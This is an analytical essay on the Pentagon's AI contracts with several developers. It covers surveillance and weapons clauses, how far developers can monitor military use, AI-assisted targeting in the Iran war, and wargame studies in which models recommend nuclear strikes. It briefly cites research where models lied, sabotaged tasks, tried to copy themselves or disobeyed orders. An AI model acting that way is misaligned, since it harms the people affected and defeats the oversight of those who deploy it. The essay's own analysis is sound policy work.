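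Suppose an analyst at a military command gives a model a month of purchased location records for an American city and asks which phones were near a protest and where each one is kept overnight. Doing this by hand for thousands of phones would take a large staff, and that requirement used to limit surveillance in practice even where the law did not. Amodei had this kind of gap in mind when he argued that existing law was not written for what AI can do.

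A contract that requires only that use be lawful allows the search if the department's lawyers consider the purchase and the analysis legal. OpenAI's original terms might not have prevented it either. The department could have argued that a search with a stated purpose was not "unconstrained", or that records anyone can buy are not "private information". The privacy terms also began "For intelligence activities", so an office that described the work as base security might have claimed that those terms did not apply.

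The amendment covers this search, since the analyst is deliberately tracking Americans with purchased data. It is the most specific protection any supplier has published. The amendment's second sentence names purchased data, which would make little sense if legal purchases were exempt. That weakens the argument a lawyer could make that the opening words, "Consistent with applicable laws", exempt whatever the law allows.

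The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" make it unclear whether incidental surveillance is allowed. Suppose the analyst is looking for a foreign agent, and the model works out the daily movements of everyone nearby to find that person. The analyst did not set out to monitor Americans but now has a record of where thousands of them sleep. Warren asked Hegseth whether the eight contracts allow such surveillance.

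Anthropic's prohibition would probably cover both searches because of their scale, whatever the analyst intended. But a ban on "mass" surveillance might not protect a single journalist or a dozen activists. OpenAI's amendment does protect them from deliberate tracking. OpenAI's surveillance terms are therefore stronger than Anthropic's in some respects and weaker in others.

### Second example: ranking targets for a drone

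Suppose a model ranks the vehicles in a drone's video by how likely each is to be an enemy launcher. An operator looks at the list, picks a vehicle and orders the strike.

Every supplier's known terms seem to allow this. The model isn't directing the weapon independently, so OpenAI's clause doesn't apply. Anthropic prohibits autonomous warfare, but here a person chooses the target. Google's clause mentions target selection, but the department would say the operator provides appropriate oversight. Peter Asaro, a philosopher who campaigns against autonomous weapons, told Scientific American that systems which produce long target lists for human approval have "automated, essentially, the targeting element", even though they fall outside narrow definitions of an autonomous weapon.

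None of the known clauses sets a minimum time for the operator to think. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group quoted by Axios, warns that an operator without a few seconds to process the information can become a rubber stamp. An operator who approves every top-ranked vehicle within a second, without checking any against other intelligence, still satisfies the contracts.

Suppose the department connects the ranking directly to the weapon, so that the drone attacks the vehicle at the top of the list. Anthropic's terms would forbid this. OpenAI's would forbid it only if a law, regulation or policy "requires human control" in this case. Warren notes that no law prohibits the department from using lethal autonomous weapons. The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", which a commander may exercise when deciding to launch. If the drone has passed its senior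 reviews, the department can argue that no rule requires a person to control the individual attack and that OpenAI's prohibition therefore does not apply.

The department, as the customer, therefore writes the condition that determines whether the supplier's limit applies. If the department relaxes its policy, the limit weakens too, unless the contract really has locked in the older version.

The cloud-only rule would not stop this drone while it has a connection, because the drone can send video to a server and receive the ranking back. Jamming or delay would make that unreliable in many battles, so the rule is still an obstacle. OpenAI could also configure its safety stack to refuse these requests, which would enforce the public red line more strictly than the contract does.

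### The documents released in September

The Intercept obtained more than 400 pages through its lawsuit, many of them heavily redacted, and reported on them in September 2026. They include some of the missing paperwork. Most of the pages concern the prototype contracts of July 2025 and their amendments. Only one contract, OpenAI's, covers a classified deployment.

All four of the 2025 contracts had an "information sharing" provision, which Biddle describes as a two-way exchange of data. The provision does not necessarily let developers see how the military uses their models. Anthropic agreed to it and still could not see the department's prompts.

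Under OpenAI's amendment of 27 February, the company's embedded engineers help government staff use the system, and the department can send the engineers to combatant commands and other "warfighting support settings". The government redacted the amendment's entire "System Oversight" section, which might contain strong audit rights or almost none. Biddle found no such section in the papers from Google and xAI, but the government had not yet released those companies' classified contracts, so this is weak evidence that their contracts lack one.

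The most disputed page concerns refusals. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that an updated contract numbered "P00003" called for a version of OpenAI's technology with "minimal refusal rates". A separate document that OpenAI and the government signed on 6 February indicates that OpenAI agreed to an expanded P00003 that day.

OpenAI spokesperson Nate Evans said that the document appeared to be an earlier draft from the department, that OpenAI had rejected the clause and that the signed contract does not contain it. The Pentagon also says the page came from a draft.

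The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the documents it received was marked as a draft. But the government's account changed during Biddle's reporting. A Justice Department lawyer first confirmed that the version with the clause was the signed one. Hours later, after Biddle contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told him to disregard the confirmation because the Pentagon needed more time to investigate. A Pentagon official then suggested there might be "some stray voltage or wires crossing" between the released files and the signed contract.

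A clerical mistake is plausible, since agencies sometimes release the wrong version of a document. But OpenAI's denial and the lawyer's first answer can't both be right, and the government could show which is wrong by releasing the signed contract. Even if the page isn't from the final version, it is good evidence of what the Pentagon wanted.

The clause may have a harmless purpose, since ordinary chatbots refuse to discuss weapons or classified material and an intelligence analyst has good reason to want fewer refusals. Anthropic also advertised its government models as refusing less. The clause matters more for OpenAI because the company relies mainly on its safety stack to defend its red lines. A contractual duty to minimize refusals would give the Pentagon grounds to object whenever that stack blocked something.

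### What a developer can see

Anthropic could not have detected a breach of its terms. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California treated it as undisputed that the company can't view the department's prompts or "access, alter, or shut down" a deployed model. Axios reported that Anthropic had told the appeals court the same.

Claude's government version includes a monitor that gives each prompt a risk score. Anthropic can't read the scores, and the monitor can't block anything. Evidence of misuse might therefore exist on the department's servers, where a cleared auditor could look for it if someone with authority ordered a search. Anthropic's lack of access helped it answer the charge of potential sabotage, but it also meant its two red lines depended on the customer's honesty.

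OpenAI claims that its arrangement lets it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines. If OpenAI runs and updates classifiers on the classified servers, it should be able to detect some breaches that Anthropic could not. For example, an analyst who types a request to monitor named American protesters would be fairly easy to catch.

Breaches are much harder to detect when the request looks like permitted use. A classifier can't determine from a request to map the movements of device 4471 whether the device belongs to an American student or a foreign officer. A ranked list of vehicles looks the same whether a person then decides what to do or a weapon launches automatically. To tell the difference, someone has to know what the wider system does with the model's output, and the Pentagon controls that information.

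The number of prompts also makes verification difficult. The department reported tens of millions on its unclassified platform in five months, and the classified figure is secret. Suppose, using invented numbers, that users send 20 million prompts and 100 of them break a red line. A classifier that catches 90% of the violations and wrongly flags one harmless prompt in a thousand would produce 90 true alarms and about 20,000 false ones. Cleared reviewers would have to examine roughly 220 flagged prompts for each real violation they found.

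OpenAI's embedded engineers can supply some of the missing context and may be the best safeguard in the agreement. But the February amendment describes their job as helping the military use the system, not auditing it. They also can't disclose classified information to the press, to customers or to OpenAI executives who lack clearance. An engineer who saw something troubling could tell cleared colleagues or an inspector general, but the public might never learn of it.

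Google reportedly agreed to adjust its filters at the government's request, so it probably could not use them to block something the government wanted to do. Outside the companies, the people best placed to detect a breach work for the department. Congress can demand answers, but its members cannot recognise a violation unless they know the terms. The department also plans a working group of developers, cloud providers and its own officials to discuss privacy and new capabilities. This could help, though its industry members would be overseeing products they sell. The Brennan Center for Justice's *The Business of Military AI* raises the same concern about the defence technology industry generally, where executives increasingly shape the testing and oversight of technologies they have a financial stake in.

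### Why termination is a weak remedy

In the contract excerpts OpenAI has published, the only remedy for a breach is termination. The excerpts don't provide for an outside audit or require the department to report violations.

OpenAI would first have to establish that a breach had occurred. Most of the limits depend on what is lawful or what department policy requires, and the department's lawyers would have an answer ready on both. The relevant facts would be secret, and only the department would know them all. The strike or search would also be over before OpenAI could win the dispute.

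The threat of termination is also strongest against a customer with no alternative, and the Pentagon has been acquiring alternatives. In September, according to Vincent, Michael told reporters that all the work involving Palantir and Maven had moved off Claude months earlier. He added that users of Maven, now a targeting and intelligence system that Palantir runs, preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok "way faster than both". Michael has a strong incentive to make the switch sound easy. But if he is even roughly right, a supplier that ended its contract would inconvenience the department for some months and permanently lose the business.

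A threat to withdraw would carry more weight from a supplier that the Pentagon could not easily replace, but it would also be more likely to invite retaliation. The government treated the possibility that Anthropic might interfere with its model as grounds for designating the company a supply chain risk. A threat weak enough to avoid retaliation would be too weak to change the department's behaviour.

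Blocking a request is a better remedy than leaving, because it works before the harm happens and doesn't end the relationship. OpenAI is the only supplier known to have kept this power on classified networks. But it may not block a request that the government insists is lawful, since Altman has said that OpenAI would not switch its tool off over a lawful decision it disliked.

### How far the terms differ in effect

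The four companies' terms differ least on the military's most likely uses of these models. The known terms of all four would let an analyst use a model to sift intelligence, plan an operation or rank targets for a person to approve. They differ more on autonomous weapons and surveillance of Americans. Only Anthropic's terms would clearly have ruled out an autonomous weapon that had passed the department's own review. OpenAI's amended contract has much stronger limits on surveillance of Americans than any reported in xAI's.

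Anthropic wanted the firmest limit on weapons but had no way to enforce it, while OpenAI accepted a weaker limit and kept some technical control. A buyer should prefer Anthropic's approach if they trust the Pentagon to honour a plain prohibition, and otherwise OpenAI's, provided that the redacted oversight section gives OpenAI the access it says it has.

The choice between them matters less once the Pentagon can use several models. Michael says users find each model has different strengths "depending on the mission". If OpenAI's filter blocks a request, an official may be able to give the same task to Grok. OpenAI's limits would still keep its own technology out of that work, which may matter a great deal to its staff, but the person under surveillance would have only the protection provided by the least restrictive contract.

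## How the models have been used in war, and what their makers knew

All the known contract terms allow the military to use a model to rank targets for a person to approve. The US military reportedly used Claude for this kind of work in its 2026 war with Iran, and neither of Anthropic's red lines prohibited it. Anthropic could not see how the military was using its model in the war, and the Pentagon has released little, so the public record consists mostly of press investigations and statements by interested parties.

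### The raid in Venezuela

Claude's use in the January 2026 raid that captured Nicolás Maduro is fairly well established. Axios reported it in February, and both sides in the dispute that followed treated it as fact.

The Pentagon has not said how Claude was used in the raid. It was available inside Palantir's software, where it could have summarised intelligence or helped with planning, but any claim that it helped choose whom to attack is guesswork. Anthropic may not have known how it was used, since one of its executives had to ask Palantir, according to Michael's disputed account. As far as is publicly known, the raid crossed neither red line, because it took place abroad and people carried it out.

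### What Maven does with a language model

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, the day after Trump told agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The phase-out had barely begun, so the military still had Claude installed. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s CEO says he doesn’t know if Claude was used* (2026), US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, was using Maven Smart System, a targeting platform that Palantir built under a $1.3 billion contract. Claude was one of several AI tools that Maven used to propose targets, rank them by importance and suggest weapons.

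The Pentagon has not published a description of how these parts fit together, but the reported functions suggest a sequence like this:

1. Maven gathers satellite images, drone video and written intelligence. Image-recognition software, which was Project Maven's original purpose, marks objects such as vehicles and buildings.
2. A language model searches the reports about a site, summarises them and may propose the site as a target.
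3. The system ranks the proposed targets.
4. It suggests a weapon for each one.
5. Military staff check the proposal, and someone with the authority to order a strike approves or rejects it.

A person decides only after software has chosen which sites to show, how to order them and how to summarise them. An error in the underlying records can go uncorrected through every step. If an old entry wrongly lists a building as military, a language model can summarise the entry accurately and still mislead the reader.

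In the case Michael described in June, by contrast, people draw up the target list themselves and a model advises on timing. The two descriptions could apply to different units or stages of the work. The difference matters because people who start with a machine's list have to find reasons to object to a target, rather than already having their own reasons for choosing it.

### The school in Minab

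On the first day of the war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab, a town in southern Iran. Amnesty International reported more than 150 deaths, including at least 120 children. A UN mission later counted 157 dead and found grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Other totals are as high as 175.

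Amnesty, Human Rights Watch and several news organisations concluded that the weapon was probably a US-made Tomahawk missile. Trump publicly blamed Iran, and Hegseth promised a "thorough probe" in March. In July, The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relayed a CNN report that the Pentagon had put off a review of the intelligence behind the strike. That month, lawmakers demanded the findings of the main investigation (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The Pentagon had still not published them by late October.

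The most detailed evidence about AI's part in the strike comes from a Bloomberg investigation in September, which cited officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises the investigation, in which the officials blamed flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staffing cuts and too much reliance on AI. Erfan's newsletter is openly hostile to the administration, and its headline overstates these findings by naming only AI as a cause. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target.

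Even if Maven did recommend the site, there is no public proof that Claude was involved. Maven combines several AI tools with image recognition and stored intelligence, and the recommendation could have come from any of them.

In a Bloomberg interview in June, Amodei called the strike "a really terrible thing to happen" and said that Anthropic did not know exactly how the military had used its models. He added that such a use would not have broken Anthropic's rules, because "a human makes the final decision", and that he thought the military had obeyed this principle. The Next Web objected that a company which doesn't know how its model was used can't know whether anyone obeyed the principle. Amodei could say what Anthropic's terms allowed, but the objection is right about the strike itself, because he had no way of telling whether a person had properly examined the target. David Petraeus,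 a retired US general, said in October that he too believed a person had made the final decision. He may well be right, but that person could still have decided hastily.

### How much checking a person can do

Central Command struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds. By 6 April it had reportedly struck 13,000, or roughly one every four minutes over the whole period.

These rates don't show how long anyone spent on a target. Many people can work at once, and planners had probably prepared much of the first day's list before the war. If 100 reviewers divided 1,000 targets among themselves and worked a 12-hour shift, they would have 72 minutes for each target, while ten reviewers would have about seven. The Pentagon has not released the real figures. The reported staffing cuts at the office responsible for protecting civilians would have left fewer people to look for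 mistakes. Erfan also writes that the military relied on AI for work that used to take human analysts hours.

People may also defer to a machine even when they have time to check it. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) warned that officials who receive a model's advice might come to carry it out "with minimal deliberation", which would in effect leave the decisions to the model. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who created Project Maven, raised a similar concern in June about adding Claude to the system: "You may have a thousand targets, but are they the right targets?" His warning carries more weight than a campaigner's would because he is hardly an opponent of military AI. In March, *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reported a Ukrainian drone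 developer's view that the Minab strike exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. Little was then known about AI's part in the strike, so his comment is better evidence about semi-autonomous weapons in general than about Minab.

The military could truthfully say that a person had approved every strike, but the number of mistaken strikes would still depend on the quality of review. Suppose that 1% of 13,000 proposed targets, or 130, are mistakes. Reviewers who catch 90% of them would let 13 through, while reviewers who catch half would let 65 through.

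More time helps only if the reviewer can check the recommendation against information the software has not already used. If the officials' account of Minab is correct, a reviewer who compared the recommendation with the same outdated image would have found nothing wrong, even after an hour.

### Are the red lines in the wrong place?

Critics can cite the Iran war to argue that Anthropic's limits are too narrow. The company fought the Pentagon over fully autonomous weapons, although the department was not publicly known to be using any frontier model for that purpose. Meanwhile, Anthropic's model was part of a system that helped select thousands of targets, which did not conflict with either of the company's red lines. Khlaaf objects that a model too unreliable to attack on its own is also too unreliable to advise on targets. This objection is strongest if reviewers approve whatever the model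 proposes.

The opposing view is that the limits rightly leave lawful targeting to the military, which has to choose targets in war. The military has the intelligence, its lawyers review the strikes, and its commanders can be punished for breaking the law of war. A supplier has none of this, and demanding a say over targets would mean asking for the operational role that Michael accused Anthropic of wanting. On this view, the remedy for Minab is better intelligence, more staff to protect civilians and a published inquiry, all of which only the government can provide.

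Which view is more convincing depends mostly on whether human approval is a real check. Decision support is meaningfully different from an autonomous weapon if reviewers have time, independent information and the freedom to say no, but otherwise the distinction mainly determines who gets the blame.

A supplier could also set conditions on the tool without choosing any targets. It could require every recommendation to show the date of its newest evidence, or require a second source before the system proposes a building as a target. These conditions would be more like an aircraft maker's load limits than a veto over missions. If the reported causes are right, they might have helped at Minab, whereas a ban on autonomous weapons would not have. None of the suppliers' known terms include them.

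### Putting the models through simulated wars

A military buyer might still have reason to prefer a developer whose models gave more cautious advice. Several research teams have tested how cautious models are by having them play national leaders or their advisers.

In an influential early study, Rivera and colleagues had eight fictional countries, all controlled by the same model, interact for 14 turns. Each turn, the countries chose from 27 actions that ranged from trade agreements to nuclear strikes. The researchers ran each of five models ten times in each of three scenarios. Every model escalated at first, sometimes suddenly and unpredictably.

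Rivera and colleagues scored each action from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for a nuclear strike. In the scenario with no initial conflict, the average scores were 20.9 for GPT-3.5, 9.8 for GPT-4, 4.8 for Claude 2.0 and 4.4 for Meta's Llama 2. Llama's low score is misleading because it took few actions, and 2.6% of them were violent, compared with almost none of Claude's or GPT-4's. The researchers judged Claude 2.0 the least inclined to escalate. They also tested a version of GPT-4 without the usual training in safety and in following instructions, and about 7% of its actions were nuclear. This suggests that a contractor who retrains a model for military use could change its behaviour a great deal.

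In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) set three newer models, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, against one another. In each game, two players led fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the early Cold War. Each model played six games against each rival and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games. Every turn, each side predicted the other's move, announced an intended action and then chose an action, which could differ from the announced one. The 30 options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and the game occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more extreme one to simulate an accident.

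Claude used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons more often than Gemini or GPT-5.2, but never escalated to all-out nuclear war. Gemini chose all-out war once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because of a simulated accident. GPT-5.2 was the most sensitive to deadlines. It used tactical weapons in 17% of its open-ended games and in every game with a time limit. Payne could not fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios they came with. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions, even when losing.

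In Payne's sample, each model appeared only 14 times, counting both sides of the game it played against itself, so one appearance changes a model's percentage by about seven points.

In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) had nine models advise a nuclear-armed country on whether to use its nuclear weapons against a country that had none and could not retaliate. Each model made this single decision 30 times in each condition. In the English-language trials where the nuclear-armed country was already winning and had no need to strike, GPT-5.2 always recommended a nuclear strike, while Claude Opus 4.6 never did.

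The largest study is *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), from the think tank CSIS and Scale AI, a company that sells AI to the military. Eight models answered 9,514 multiple-choice prompts five times each, giving about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, the share of answers that recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models.

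The table compares the American developers on the most similar measures.

| Study and measure | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivera and colleagues: nuclear share of actions, no initial conflict | 0% | 0% (GPT-4), 0.2% (GPT-3.5) | Not tested |
| Payne: appearances with tactical nuclear use | 86% | 64% | 79% |
| Payne: appearances with deliberate all-out nuclear war | 0% | 0% | 7% |
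| Touchent: launches when already winning, in English | 0% to 40% | 100% | 53% to 79% |
| Jensen and colleagues: answers recommending nuclear use | 0% | Under 2% | 1.9% |

### Was any developer's model reliably more cautious?

Claude does well on most of these measures, but not reliably enough to make Anthropic the safe choice. In Payne's games, it had the highest rate of nuclear use on the battlefield. Models from the same company also differ. In Touchent's test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched 40% of the time in the situation where Opus never did. Opus launched 90% of the time when its country was losing. Jensen and colleagues found Claude among the least forceful models in a crisis, but it refused to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven models.

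Small changes to a prompt can matter more than the choice of developer. Sonnet's launch rate with an English prompt rose from 40% to 93% when Touchent told it to do all its reasoning in English. With the original prompt in Japanese, it never launched when it was already winning. Repeating a question can also change the answer. Jensen and colleagues got the same answer all five times on only 43% of the crisis prompts, and on 24% a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

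Caution in a test also doesn't guarantee caution later. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, cite a 2025 study of 12 models in which some disobeyed orders by launching simulated nuclear strikes. They point out that weapons inspectors could tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one by measuring neutrons, but no comparable test for AI can detect a harmful outcome in advance.

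These results may not carry over to real use for other reasons too. Developers have since released newer models, and the versions they supply to governments may behave differently from the public ones. The simulations also push models towards particular decisions. Touchent tells the model that its leaders expect to win and makes launching the surest way to do so. He presented the decision as a board game because several models refused to answer a direct question about nuclear use. Jensen and colleagues warn that a model's instructions, documents and tools may change its behaviour, so each military system needs its own evaluation.

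The simulations mostly test whether a model would start or widen a war. In Iran, people had already made that decision, and Maven was reportedly used to find and rank targets. A model that never recommends a nuclear strike could still rank a school near the top of a target list because an old record describes the building as military. A more useful test would be to give each developer's model target files with planted errors, such as a school that opened after the last satellite image was taken, and count how often the model points them out.

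## Rivalry with China and the pace of military adoption

Testing every model on target files with planted errors would take time, and the Pentagon's leaders think they have little of it because they see themselves in a race with China for military advantage. Frontier developers, meanwhile, are racing one another for customers. Each race speeds up the other, because competition between developers gives the military better models every few months, and the military's fear of falling behind gives developers a large customer and a patriotic reason to serve it.

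Foreign governments may see competition among AI developers as part of the rivalry between states. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites research on how Chinese military analysts reacted to AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that surpassed human players at the board game Go. The analysts treated private companies' abilities as "an extension of state capabilities". Developers that think they are competing only with each other may therefore alarm foreign militaries.

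### The argument that democracies must lead

The strongest version of the argument starts with the claim that AI will largely determine which countries can win wars or credibly threaten them. China's government will build military AI whatever Americans do, and no election or independent court can make it stop. If democracies hold back, AI surveillance and autonomous weapons will still be built, and a dictatorship is more likely to have the best ones and use them to coerce its neighbours. A small lead could also grow, because capable models help to build better ones, so the effects of a few years of restraint might be impossible to undo. Finally, a country that is well ahead has more room to be careful. Similarly, in Armstrong and colleagues' race model, the leading team takes more precautions the further ahead it is.

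Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and the Pentagon all use a version of this argument, but they disagree about what limits to set. Anthropic refused two uses, partly because it thinks AI could also help a democratic government abuse its own citizens. OpenAI accepted "all lawful purposes" and relied on technical controls. Google deleted its ban on weapons work. The Pentagon thinks suppliers should set no limits beyond the law. Its chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, has rejected calls to slow AI development, and Graham quotes him as calling "unilateral disarmament" the wrong approach.

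The same premise leads to four different sets of limits, so the limits must depend on something else. The argument gives a democracy a good reason to want capable military AI, but it doesn't settle whether a model should choose targets by itself or track the movements of the country's own citizens.

### What the January 2026 strategy orders

The Pentagon's version became policy on 9 January 2026, when the Department of War (2026) issued its *Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, a six-page memorandum from Hegseth to senior leaders. The public text refers to "adversaries" without naming China, and asserts that the United States already leads them in military AI.

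Hegseth wrote that military AI would be a race for the foreseeable future and that "speed wins". He told the department to treat moving too slowly as a greater risk than "imperfect alignment". He did not define "alignment", which could mean how well a model's behaviour matches its users' intentions or how well different offices agree. If he meant the first, he was telling commanders to accept models that sometimes do the wrong thing. He gave no estimate of either risk to support this judgement, which is central to the strategy.

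The orders that follow require the department to be able to deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release, and make this a "primary procurement criterion". Hegseth also told the department to require "any lawful use" language in contracts and to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". This puts a developer that attaches its own conditions at a disadvantage from the start.

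The 30-day clock starts only when a model is public, so the rule puts less pressure on a developer's safety testing than on the government's own checks. Hegseth listed testing, evaluation and certification among the possible "blockers", alongside slow contracting and reluctance to share data. According to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*, a new Barrier Removal Board meets monthly and can waive any requirement that is not in a statute. Most of the Pentagon's rules on autonomous weapons are in Directive 3000.09, which is not a statute. The strategy doesn't mention the directive, which has its own waiver procedure, so it is unclear whether the board could waive any of the directive's reviews.

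Hegseth also wanted competition inside the department. Officials must track how fast teams deploy AI, how much staff use it and its "mission impact", and future funding will depend mainly on the last two. Mission impact could include mistakes, but the public text contains no instruction to count wrong answers or harm to civilians. A team that spends an extra month looking for errors will score worse on speed and may get no credit for what it finds.

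The strategy set up seven leading projects. One, Agent Network, develops AI agents for everything from planning a campaign to "kill chain execution", which means carrying out the steps from finding a target to striking it. Another, Open Arsenal, aims to turn intelligence into weapons "in hours not years". A third is GenAI.mil, the website for office work.

There is a reasonable case for adopting new models quickly, because they are often more reliable than year-old ones and can reduce some errors. But speed can also put a poorly understood system inside a secret network. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) argues that the government should treat models on such networks as it treats employees with security clearances. In research settings, models have lied, sabotaged tasks and tried to copy themselves elsewhere. Pistillo and colleagues accept that models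 may not behave this way in real use. But they are concerned that the government's programmes for catching leakers and saboteurs mostly define an insider as a person, so nobody may be watching the models in the same way. They recommend hostile testing before deployment and continuous monitoring afterwards, both of which would count as delays under the strategy.

### What GenAI.mil's user numbers measure

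GenAI.mil grew from 80,000 users at its December 2025 launch to 1.5 million by mid-June, according to *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* (Constantin, 2026). It had almost 1.7 million in early July, according to *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (Kelley, 2026), and the September count was more than 2 million in one week. These numbers don't all measure the same thing. For instance, Constantin describes the June figure as daily users, while other reports give it as the number of people using the platform.

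The count of power users in Harper (2026), *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*, is probably a better guide to how many people rely on the system. It is about a quarter of the weekly total. Some of the rest may be using AI because a superior told them to, and such orders raise the number of users whether or not they improve the work. One official told Vincent that he had banned his team from bringing him any product they hadn't run through AI at least once.

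Another official said he could do in 20 minutes with a personal Claude subscription what took four hours on government systems. He blamed the platform, which did not let him build agents or connect the model to his inbox. This is one person's estimate, but it suggests the Pentagon could gain a good deal by improving the software around the models it already has.

Adoption can be slow even when suppliers give the Pentagon the freedom it wants. By February, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026), OpenAI, Google and xAI had all agreed to remove their safeguards for the military's unclassified systems. In June, Kelley and Konkel's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT to debut on GenAI.mil in ‘early July’* (2026) reported when ChatGPT was due on the platform. Vincent's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (2026) reported that ChatGPT and Grok arrived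 on 31 August, so OpenAI and xAI took more than six months to reach most of the Pentagon's staff. Months of security testing had come first, according to Tucker's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026).

### How quickly the Pentagon replaced Claude

Claude was harder to remove than an office chatbot because it ran on classified networks and inside Maven, the targeting platform. In February a senior official told Axios that rival models were "just behind" for specialised government work. On 17 March, Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reported Stanley's estimate that it would take more than a month even to start moving operations in Iran to another model.

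In May the department announced agreements with eight companies for its classified networks. In September Michael said that Maven had switched "months ago", which puts the change between mid-April and the summer. The rest of the switch took longer. Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026) carried a BBC report of 5 October that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools, about a month after its own deadline.

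This was still faster than some contractors had expected. Joe Saunders, who runs the contractor RunSafe Security, had warned in March that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months, according to Air Force Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026). Either he was too pessimistic or the department shortened its checks, and the second would be worrying.

It is much harder to tell how well the replacements work. Shyam Sankar, Palantir's technology chief, said in October that the change had not affected operations (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). He listed models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, as well as Nvidia's Nemotron, whose weights anyone can download. Sankar has an interest in reporting no impact, since he also credits the ability to switch models with driving Palantir's commercial growth.

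Staff and contractors gave a different account in March. One contractor told Reuters that Claude was the best model and that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. Some staff had gone back to searching large datasets by hand in Excel. Developers stood to lose agents they had built to sift data, and a few people delayed the switch, hoping for a settlement. Michael later said that Maven users found Grok much faster than the other models, which does not rule out the inconsistency the contractor described.

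The complaints also date from the most disruptive weeks, so they don't show that the replacements were still worse in October. Error rates for Maven before and after the change would be better evidence than either side's impressions, but nobody has published them.

Replacing Claude in a Pentagon targeting system created a temporary but serious danger. In Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, a source close to Palantir said that swapping the model itself was simple. The people using it were harder to change. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official who studies automation bias, pointed out that experienced users had learned where Claude tended to go wrong. After a switch, they would look for Claude's mistakes while the new model made different ones. The Pentagon made the switch during or soon after a war, so those errors could have been harmful.

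Anthropic's refusal never left the military without a model, because Claude kept running during the phase-out. At most, the refusal delayed the two uses Anthropic objected to by a few months, until another company's model was running on the same networks. The Pentagon also lost working time and had to rebuild software because it chose to remove Claude from everything, including the work Anthropic was willing to do.

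### What is known about Chinese military use

The clearest public evidence comes from Chinese research papers and purchasing records. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers with links to the People's Liberation Army had built a military chatbot, ChatBIT, on an early version of Meta's Llama. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but the company could not stop people who had already downloaded the model. Within days, Meta announced its exception for the American military.

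DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that also releases its models for anyone to download, appears more often in recent records. In October 2025 Reuters found references to its models in a dozen military tenders from that year, and to Alibaba's Qwen in one. Norinco, a state-owned arms maker, had shown a military vehicle that it said ran on DeepSeek. These records are a year old, and a tender only shows what an army wants to buy. It doesn't show whether the product works or has reached any soldiers.

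The Chinese military can download DeepSeek's models without asking the company, so its use of them would not show that DeepSeek is cooperating. A senior American official told Reuters in June 2025 that the company was willingly helping China's military and intelligence services, but did not release evidence that outsiders could check.

Chinese companies would find it much harder to refuse. Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with state intelligence work. The law also requires intelligence agencies to respect people's lawful rights, but a company that objected would have to rely on courts that answer to the Communist Party. No Chinese developer is publicly known to have turned down its military and then sued the government, as Anthropic did.

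The contrast is real but easy to exaggerate. The Chinese law covers intelligence work, not every military purchase, and the American government threatened to use emergency powers to make Anthropic supply Claude without limits. The main difference is that Anthropic could refuse in public, take the government to court and win one of its two cases.

On public tests, the best Chinese models trail the best American ones by months. This gap is weak evidence about the military balance, because the tests mostly measure skills such as coding and reasoning. An army with a slightly weaker model that is well connected to its sensors and weapons could do better than one that can use the best model only through a website.

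The documents therefore support the claim that China's military wants commercial AI and is trying to use it. They do not show how well its systems work, how much human control its commanders require, or whether China would refuse every limit that the United States also accepted. The argument that democracies must lead depends heavily on the assumption that it would.

### When preparing for the worst makes it likelier

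In a security dilemma, one state's effort to make itself safer leaves another feeling less safe, so the second arms in response. Both can end up less secure even if neither wanted a war. AI makes the problem worse because satellites can count missile silos but can't show what an AI model can do. A Chinese planner who reads that the Pentagon thinks "speed wins" has a reason to hurry too, and American officials can then cite China's haste as proof that they were right. But China might not slow down even if the United States did. It may want the advantage for its own sake, in which case American restraint would help it catch up.

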